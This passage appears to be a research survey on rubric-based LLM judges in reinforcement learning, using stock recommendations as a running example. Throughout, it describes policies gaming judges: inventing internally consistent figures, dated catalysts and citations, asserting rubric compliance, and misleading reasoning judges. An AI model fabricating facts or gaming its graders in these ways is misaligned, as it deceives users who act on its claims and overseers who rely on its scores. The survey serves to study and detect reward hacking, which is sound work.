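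A judge can check arithmetic without outside knowledge. If a recommendation reports net income of \$72 million, 40 million shares and earnings of \$2.40 a share, the judge can divide income by shares and get \$1.80. At least one of the three numbers is therefore wrong, though the judge can't tell which. It can also catch a claim that growth from \$1.90 to \$2.40 is 41%, when it is 26%, or that 25 times \$2.40 is \$72, when it is \$60. But if the policy had also invented net income of \$96 million, the three figures would agree. And an honest model that has read the 10-K can make a multiplication error, so a contradiction is a sign of carelessness more than of fabrication. A policy trained with a judge that checks arithmetic would presumably learn to invent consistent figures.

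### Right, wrong and missing references

The most relevant controlled test of reference answers is *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), in which finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered these questions and 40 general mathematics and reasoning questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. Experts marked a response wrong if it contained any error. Five of the six models then judged the same responses under three conditions: with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference.

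The table shows how closely two of the judges agreed with the experts when marking one response at a time. It uses Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference given to the judge | GPT-4o, questions it had answered correctly | GPT-4o, questions it had got wrong | Llama 3.3 70B, answered correctly | Llama 3.3 70B, got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
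| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| The judge's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| The expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its unaided marking was barely better than chance, with an agreement of 0.16 (plus or minus about 0.14). Seeing an expert's answer raised agreement to 0.81. Seeing its own answer didn't help, as expected, since that answer was wrong. The smallest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, could mark better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one.

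These are 2024 models, and the questions concern accounting rules and formulas. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the first nine months. A better judge can work out the expense, \$7,875, from the payments given in the question. Current judges would surely answer more of these finance questions correctly and need the reference less for them. But no judge can work out the latest earnings of a small company like Tarnholt from a request for advice on its shares, so without a reference even a current judge lacks the correct answer, as GPT-4o did on the questions it got wrong.

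Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references that a person had edited to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one, largely because the judges rejected correct responses. Agreement did not fall when the reference belonged to a different question (0.50). A rubric that still gives Tarnholt's latest annual earnings as \$1.90 may be worse than one with no figure, because the judge would mark down a response that used the figure from the new 10-K.

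Model-written references need particular care. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of the 40 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of that kind, but without the filings it has the same information limit as the judge. If it writes "fiscal 2025 earnings were \$2.40" into a rubric from memory, the judge will grade answers against the invented figure.

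References can also go wrong by omission. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges had summaries of both the old and new documents, and in some runs they also had a line from a record of replacements. For 24 replaced standards, the researchers had deleted the link to the replacement, so the record showed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the summaries alone, but only 1 when the faulty record was added. Catches fell from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13 to 0 for Gemma 4 26B. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except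 Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms.

A rubric's reference figures are a similar kind of record. Suppose an answer says that Tarnholt published its fiscal 2025 results in February, then gives \$1.90, the fiscal 2024 figure, as the latest. An attentive judge could notice the conflict from the answer alone, but it might well accept the answer if the rubric also listed \$1.90 as the latest figure. This extrapolates to earnings from a test on internet standards, but the judges in that test were much more recent than Krumdick's.

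### Uncertain wording and invented citations

A judge that can't check a claim may still react to how sure the answer sounds or how well sourced it looks. In an early test, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to some answers to trivia-style questions without changing their content. The judges then marked the answers with the reference answers available. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in neutral wording and 73.7% in uncertain wording. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly. Human markers, on a sample of 100 answers, were 87.3% accurate with neutral wording and 87.0% with uncertain wording.

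If a judge of stock recommendations had the same bias, the honest sentence "fiscal 2025 earnings were \$1.80, though I could not find the quarterly breakdown" might lose the points for its earnings figure. Criteria that reward conviction might lower its score further, and each penalty would train the policy to drop the caveat.

Newer judges seem much better at handling assertive wording, but worse at handling invented citations. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the right answer over a wrong one on general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. In one set of 500 pairs, the researchers made the wrong answer assertive and the right one uncertain. In another, they added invented studies and institutions to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. The table shows how often each judge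 picked the right answer.

| Judge | Wrong answer assertive, right answer uncertain | Wrong answer with invented citations | Invented citations, judge warned about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Uncertain wording may still matter despite the 99% result, because choosing between two answers seems to be easier than marking a single answer, which is what rubric judges do. GPT-4o lost 19 points on uncertain wording in the 2024 test when it marked single answers. When it chose between an uncertain right answer and an assertive wrong one, it picked the right one 90.3% of the time, only 3 points below its score with neutral wording.

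Yin and colleagues report no scores for unaltered answers, so the exact effect of the citations is unknown. But Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on the assertive pairs, which came from the same benchmark, that it could probably have identified most of the correct answers here too, and the invented sources probably led it to choose wrongly in about a fifth of cases. Asking the judge to review its own decision for bias corrected only 28 of its 106 errors. In a typical review, the judge identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still approved its decision because the answer was relevant to the question.

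Earlier studies used similar methods. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) attached book citations, website references and quotations from famous people to answers, following a design by Chen and colleagues. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) added false appeals to authority to wrong options in ten-option multiple-choice questions. The average accuracy of five judges fell from 0.61 to 0.47 in mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.51 in history. On pairs of answers that people had ranked by preference, the false appeals made little difference on three datasets and raised accuracy on the fourth, from 0.66 to 0.74. One possible reason is that a dubious citation makes the judge examine the answer more closely.

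Citations can also cast doubt on true claims. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models, as answerers rather than judges, on true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. An invented citation raised the error rate on true claims in all seven, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations raised it in six. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors in three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, and increased them in three others. If judges react the same way, they could wrongly flag a grounded recommendation that cites the company's 10-K more often than one that cites nothing.

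In the stock case, the judge usually has no memory to check the citation against. A model can easily write "According to the 10-K filed on 12 February 2026" before a figure such as \$2.40, and a closed-book judge can't open the document. The answer would fully meet a criterion such as "cites a company filing".

### What a stronger judge changes

Much of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced. Stronger judges know more and reason better, which removes several kinds of error.

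Stronger judges are much better at recognizing whether an answer's text meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of all criteria by the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini 10.3% and GPT-5 4.4%. This difference matters a good deal because a weak judge's errors can multiply as a policy trains against it. But neither the judges nor the panel had reference documents. When a criterion asks for a figure and the answer contains an invented one, GPT-5 and the panel will both mark the criterion as met, and the comparison counts that as agreement.

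Stronger reasoning helps where the judge can work out the answer for itself. Wang and colleagues found that false authority cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, from 0.60 to 0.33 in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. In history, where the judge has to remember the answer, the two lost almost the same amount (0.18 and 0.17), and in psychology both lost 0.12. But a smaller reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 lost more than plain Llama did in three of the four subjects. In a stock recommendation, a judge can work out only whether the sums are right and the argument is consistent.

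More knowledge raises $k$ for well-known companies and past years, but not for results published after the judge's training text ended, and stock recommendations nearly always rely on the latest results. Retraining the judge every quarter would shorten the gap, but a recommendation written the morning after an earnings release would still use results that weren't in the training text. Giving the judge search or the filings would address this, but it would no longer be a closed-book judge.

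A stronger judge probably helps more with the unjustified multiple than with the other two fabrications, because a missing justification is visible in the text. A good judge can mark down a premium multiple that comes without named peers. But if the policy writes "peers trade at 24 to 26 times forward earnings", the judge needs the peers' share prices and earnings forecasts to check the claim.

Policies also improve, and their inventions may become harder to check. In law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, and draw on a wider, less familiar set of cases that are individually harder to verify. A stock-writing policy that developed the same way would move from inventing headline earnings to inventing segment margins, supplier contracts and regional approvals, about which even a judge with very broad knowledge can recall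 little.

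## Experiments that train models on rubric scores

Tests of judges use a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change in response to the judge's scores, so a mistake the judge rarely makes at first can become common. Several research teams measured this in 2026 by training models on rubric scores and having other judges grade the models' answers. None trained on stock recommendations. They worked mainly on medicine and science, where a strong judge can recall many of the relevant facts, which it could not do for Tarnholt's latest earnings.

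### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, two on 12,519 medical questions and two on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one copy trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded each copy's answers to 300 test questions, but the reward did not include these grades.

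Their main measure is the exploitation rate. It takes the criteria that the policy has just started to get credit for and asks what share of them, by weight, the panel rejects. For criterion $k$ of question $i$, let $n_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $u_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject it now. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,n_{ik}\,u_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,n_{ik}}.$$

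If a stock-writing policy newly earned 3 points for a clear rating, 3 for a dated catalyst and 2 for earnings figures, and the panel rejected only the earnings figures, the rate would be 2/8, or 25%.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

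The rate can rise without the policy learning anything new. It counts only new credits, so if real improvements run out while the judge keeps making random mistakes, those mistakes become a larger share of the new credits. Other measurements show more directly that the weak judge misdirected training. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. The weak-judge policy still ended above its starting point, so training on a poor judge lost only part of the gain.

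The reference panel is made up of models, and it also makes grading errors. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The strong training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it counts only unanimous rejections, but some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs.

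A developer who can't afford a panel at every checkpoint could use a cheaper warning sign from the same experiments, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then measure how much less probable it finds those answers when the rubric is absent:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right),$$

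where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is negative on average, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each run, it followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's score gave no signal to stop. For stocks, however, the usefulness of this signal depends on what the policy writes when it sees the rubric. A policy that reads "names a dated catalyst" might invent one, and the gap would then record progress towards invention. The prompt in these experiments told the policy to stay truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood.

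### How judges give too much credit

For each of 53,447 cases in which judges gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error occurred about equally often. The stock examples in the table are invented for illustration.

| The judge's error | Share of cases | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dated catalyst and its effect on earnings. The answer gives the date, 30 June, and says nothing about earnings. |
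| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks which year's earnings the multiple applies to. The answer says only "25 times earnings", and the judge works out the year from the \$60 target. |
| Checks the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a comparison with the multiples of named peers. The answer says "in line with the sector". |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Training increased the number of errors but barely changed these proportions.

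A careful reader could catch all three from the text, but fabrication is harder to catch that way. The panel had no documents to check against, so it would usually credit an invented FDA date, just as the training judge did. A policy that writes stock recommendations could therefore have an exploitation rate near zero and still make up its catalysts.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one policy increasingly asserted that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric no longer distinguished between answers on those prompts. The researchers regraded answers containing such assertions with a prompt that told the judge to ignore the assertions and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. That rule would expose a missing valuation,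 because the judge would have nothing to quote, but not an invented earnings figure, which the judge could quote word for word.

### When the strong judge's favourite is the worse answer

The most relevant result for fabrication comes from the medical run with the strong judge, where few credits were wrong by the panel's standard. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when rating the same answers for general quality without a rubric.

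| Rating without a rubric, from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. On the judges' scale, a 5 for factual correctness meant one or two incorrect claims and a 3 meant three or four, so the average answer fell from about 5 to about 4. All three judges gave lower scores for factual correctness, but the drop was 0.55 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.11 with Gemini 3 Pro.

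These judges had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and their correctness scale counts errors, not the share of claims that are wrong, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Counting errors seems reasonable for stock recommendations too, because an investor who acts on one false claim in a long thesis isn't helped by the other claims being true. A reader who wanted broad coverage might still prefer the trained policy's answers.

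Across the four training runs, a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The medical policy's ratings also fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.42 for factual correctness and 0.24 for overall quality. The questions probably made the difference, because the policy's answers to them lengthened less. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, but they can't explain the smaller fall because the policy never trained on them and the judges didn't see them.

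The rubric-free judges had no reference documents either. They could catch false medical claims from memory, but memory would seldom be enough to check a small company's latest results. A developer who copied this check for stock recommendations could see the answers get longer and less focused, but might miss a fall in factual correctness.

### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, 34.9 points, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Criteria that prohibit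 something, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", fell by 6.3 points.

Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total. To test whether these changes were related, the researchers followed 200 prompts across eight checkpoints and compared each answer with the average for its own prompt. Hard questions would otherwise have hidden the pattern, because their answers have both low rubric scores and many errors.

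| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Given the bottom row, the policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Its false claims increased as it met more presence-based criteria, but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed. A longer stock thesis would carry the same risk, since each added segment margin or supplier contract is another chance to be wrong.

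Fabricating a detail in response to a criterion that asks for one is a different process, and the medical rubrics offered less opportunity for it. Almost half their weight was on specific assertions, such as "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". A false answer cannot satisfy such a criterion, and a reference figure in a stock rubric has the same effect. Only 17.9% of the weight was on criteria that leave the policy to supply the facts, such as "Lists at least three symptoms". If a stock rubric relies more heavily on criteria that leave the facts to the policy, these experiments may understate how much fabrication it would reward.

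Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't show that the balance of criteria caused the errors. They didn't run the direct test, which would have been to train a second policy on a rubric that gives more weight to absence-based criteria.

### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a controlled test of another possible cause, scoring answers by adding up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B three times each, with different random seeds. On medical questions, the smaller model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right, which the researchers had kept out of training. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

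A policy rewarded by a weighted sum of rubric scores can make up for a missing decision with easy extras. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase. A rubric for stock recommendations might well reward "FDA decision by 30 June" in the same way, even with no analysis. The edits did not test whether the judge scored real and invented items differently.

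Shortening the answers by 42% did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone did not explain the fall. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, so that an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the smaller policy scored 36.8 and the larger one 45.8, compared with 26.0 and 29.5 when the points were simply added up. The smaller policy still scored well below the 54.1 it had reached before training.

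The decline also depended on the subject and the judge. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. Both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. Stock recommendations combine factual claims with persuasive writing, so none of these subjects is a clear guide to them.

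Grouping could even make fabrication more attractive. If the catalyst, valuation and earnings figures in the 14-point Tarnholt rubric were put in one group worth 8 points, an honest answer that has no catalyst to name would lose the whole group and score 6 instead of 11. An answer with an invented FDA date would still score 14, or 12 if the judge detected the invention.

Even if the 2-point criterion on unsupported claims is moved into the group, inventing a catalyst date can raise an answer's score and can never lower it. An honest answer without a catalyst gets 4 points. An answer with an invented date gets 14 if the invention goes undetected, and if it is detected, the answer forfeits the group's 10 points and still gets 4. To remove this incentive, the group would have to accept a statement that no dated catalyst is on record.

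A developer could make that change before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes this general kind of early repair, on the grounds that methods that act during training leave the rubric's defects in place.

### Judges that reason

Another possible remedy is a judge that reasons at length before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train policies on general user requests. The stronger model was also the reference judge for the finished policies.

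Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended with high scores from that judge and falling scores from the reference. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. When gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each request, an untuned Qwen3-14B judge's agreement with that model rose from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and a tuned judge's rose from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies trained with the tuned judge and its rubrics still scored well with that judge and badly with the reference.

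Reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. The policies trained with them scored highly with the reference too, but the best of those policies did so by writing text that misled the judges, including GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, rather than by answering better.

Tests on fixed answers did little to predict these results. Two small reasoning judges agreed with the reference almost equally well, at 85.9 for the one trained on the reference's written reasoning and 85.1 for the one trained only on its scores. Policies trained with the first judge later scored highly with the reference, while the scores of those trained with the second declined. A developer choosing a judge for stock recommendations therefore can't rely only on its score on sample reports, and also has to test it on answers from a policy trained against it.

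### Planting a known bias

In most training runs, nobody knows an answer's true quality, and a judge has several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias in its favour and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. An invented earnings figure fits this description if the points it earns belong to $B$.

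To observe the process, the researchers planted one known bias at a time. An ordinary judge gave each answer a rubric score, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed format, a warm closing phrase or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on general instructions and on medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The researchers used the ordinary judge's score as the measure of true quality, so that measure was again a model's opinion.

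Some planted biases did more harm than others. Medical training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score instead fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while with the bonuses for words and tone it rose slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

Policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. In the medical runs, they began exploiting warm closing phrases at about step 68 and self-praise at about step 460. Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so ordinary learning discouraged it at first. The pattern rests on six runs, but it is discouraging for stock recommendations. Good recommendations contain precise figures and dated events, so a policy would learn early in training to include them, whether or not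 it had real ones.

They propose a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones to find a shortcut that is spreading. It never sees the planted bonus. The best version found hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when the hacking started fell within the reference range in four runs and was five or six steps early in the other two. Simpler monitors, which read samples from fixed checkpoints, missed the hacking in three of the six. The detector shows a developer when to look but doesn't change the reward. Invented catalysts would also be harder for it to detect, because a growing number of precise dates looks like an improvement until someone checks them.

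### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric at every step to try to stop policies from exploiting a fixed set of criteria. It hides a random portion of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, when it calculates the reward. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to keep a policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion is often hidden.

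Without the method, they saw the familiar divergence between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it on unfamiliar questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

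The table compares the 8-billion-parameter policies late in training, using averages over steps 400 to 600. "Wrongly credited" means that the training judge accepted a criterion and the stronger judge rejected it.

| Subject and method | Stronger judge's score | Criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, half the criteria hidden | 30.1% | 37.2% |
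| Science, full rubric | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, half the criteria hidden | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The best scores reached during training were similar with and without the method, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from it. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, slightly below the result with the full rubric.

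The evidence is also weaker than the consistent direction of the results suggests, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. Their largest medical gain, 3 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2% with half the criteria hidden, against 23.2% with the full rubric. When they repeated the run with half the criteria hidden, it scored 23.1%. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance, but no repeat run confirms it.

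Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two repeated runs, and it disappears when the comparison uses the better run.

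The method probably has a limited effect on fabrication because, before GRPO rescales the rewards, hiding each criterion with probability $f$ just multiplies every answer's average advantage by $1-f$. This makes training noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, but it doesn't change which answers do better on average. If an invented catalyst and a real one earn the same 3 points under the full rubric, they still earn the same average score when the criterion appears half the time.

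Randomly hiding criteria can also remove the penalty for invented claims. With three of Tarnholt's six criteria hidden at each step, the criterion on unsupported claims is missing half the time, and an invention then does not lower the score even if the judge would have detected it. Yang and colleagues mention exempting chosen criteria from hiding as a possible extension, but have not tested it.

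## Experiments that reward decisiveness or abstention

The rubrics in those training runs rewarded many things at once, so the results don't show how much harm comes specifically from rewarding firm answers. Two other kinds of experiment come closer to isolating that effect. In one, researchers ask questions that the evidence can't settle and see whether a rubric scores a firm answer above an honest one. In the other, they train models with separate rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions. None of these experiments used stock recommendations.

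### Questions the evidence can't settle

Qin and colleagues built *ImpossibleRubrics* from 169 such questions. Each comes with an evidence packet, a small set of documents that are the only permitted source, and asks for a firm conclusion that the packet doesn't support. A version about stocks might include Tarnholt's 10-K and recent announcements, none of which mentions an FDA application, and ask the model to state the date of the FDA's decision without hedging.

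Each question also has a certificate, which explains why the packet can't support the conclusion and sets out what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The model that writes the rubric sees the question and the packet but not the certificate. A second model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score highly, and a judge scores it alongside a prepared honest answer. Finally, a checking model compares the second model's answer with the certificate. If $a^*$ is that answer, $a_0$ is the honest one and $J$ is the judge's score, the rubric counts as exploited when

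$$J(a^*)\ge J(a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad a^*\ \text{violates the certificate}.$$

A rubric can be very strict and still pass, provided that the honest answer scores higher.

The unsupported "0.0%" mentioned earlier came from a question about the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, to be answered as a single percentage with one decimal place. The packet, which excerpts a 2022 review, reports no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients, so it supports no such percentage. Claude Sonnet still wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding hedging and 20 for putting the chance of prevention at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the packet gives no basis for an estimate, scored 36.

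Giving the judge access to the documents would not have fixed this, because the rubric awarded points for the unsupported number. A criterion such as "States the date of the FDA decision" would likewise award points for an unsupported date, even if the judge could read all of Tarnholt's filings.

### A decisive rubric on the hardest questions

For their central comparison, Qin and colleagues used 45 hard questions, chosen because at least two of three early rubric-writing models had produced exploitable rubrics for them. One rubric, used for every question, rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging, as a developer might do to get conviction from a stock-picking model. Under this rubric, answers that violated the certificate matched or beat the honest one on 64% of the questions (95% interval 49% to 78%). With rubrics built from the certificates, this happened on none of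 the 45.

The zero shows that a rubric can favour honesty on these questions if its writer knows which claims the evidence supports. It is weaker evidence of how safe such rubrics are in general, because the certificate supplied both the rubric and the standard that the checking model applied. The certificate rubrics also applied a strict zero rule to any unsupported claim.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferring decisiveness either, because one rubric was generic while the other contained what amounts to an answer key. Without a third case that used a generic rubric with no such preference, nobody can tell how much of the 64% the preference caused.

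A rubric can reward invention even if the developer never writes "be decisive" into it. In one experiment, eleven models wrote a rubric for each question. The prompt asked only for a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100, and mentioned neither decisiveness nor refusal. On the hard questions, the rubrics from seven models did at least as badly as the decisive rubric, with exploit rates from 67% to 98%. Those from Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 did better, at 36% to 51%. Qin and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion, such as one that requires a threshold, can force an answer to include a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

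On 150 questions not selected for difficulty, the rates were much lower, from 8% to 26%. They also depended on what was wrong with the evidence. With three Claude models writing the rubrics, the rate was 52% to 60% where the packet held too little evidence, 16% to 24% where credible sources conflicted, and zero where the packet contradicted the question's premise. If the same holds for stocks, a rubric writer with the filings would guard well against an earnings figure that the 10-K contradicts but badly against a catalyst that no document mentions.

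Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The rate on the hard questions fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for one version of GPT-5.6, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only the last drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. Qin and colleagues did not test whether the new rubrics rewarded refusal too readily.

### Where the decisive rubric did no harm

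Results on questions that have an answer suggest that rewarding conviction is not harmful in itself. Qin and colleagues wrote 48 such questions, each with a correct answer, a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. Under rubrics written by three Claude models, the correct answer ranked first in all 144 cases. It also ranked first in all 36 cases reported for the decisive rubric.

Qin and colleagues call this a weak check. No model was trying to exploit the rubrics, so the result isn't comparable with the 64%. Even the decisive rubric passed, so the check can't distinguish a good rubric from a mediocre one.

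Another small test had no adversary. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard questions without seeing the rubric, and the judge used a rubric written by Claude Opus to pick the best one. The chosen answer violated the certificate 28% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The judge chose an honest answer on all 13 questions for which Sonnet had written one, so all the violations came from the other five.

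This is good evidence that an ordinary model-written rubric can steer selection towards honest answers. But the evidence covers only 13 questions, and choosing among five answers puts far less pressure on a rubric than hundreds of training steps do.

The measured rates also depend heavily on the checking model. Qin and colleagues took one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the model that compared the answers with the certificates. The exploit rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of the benchmark's authors had earlier rated 40 answers without seeing the verdicts and agreed with an Opus checker on 38, which gives some support to the lowest figure. The 64% for the decisive rubric also came from an Opus checker, so a different checker might well have produced a higher rate, and might also have found violations under the certificate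 rubrics.

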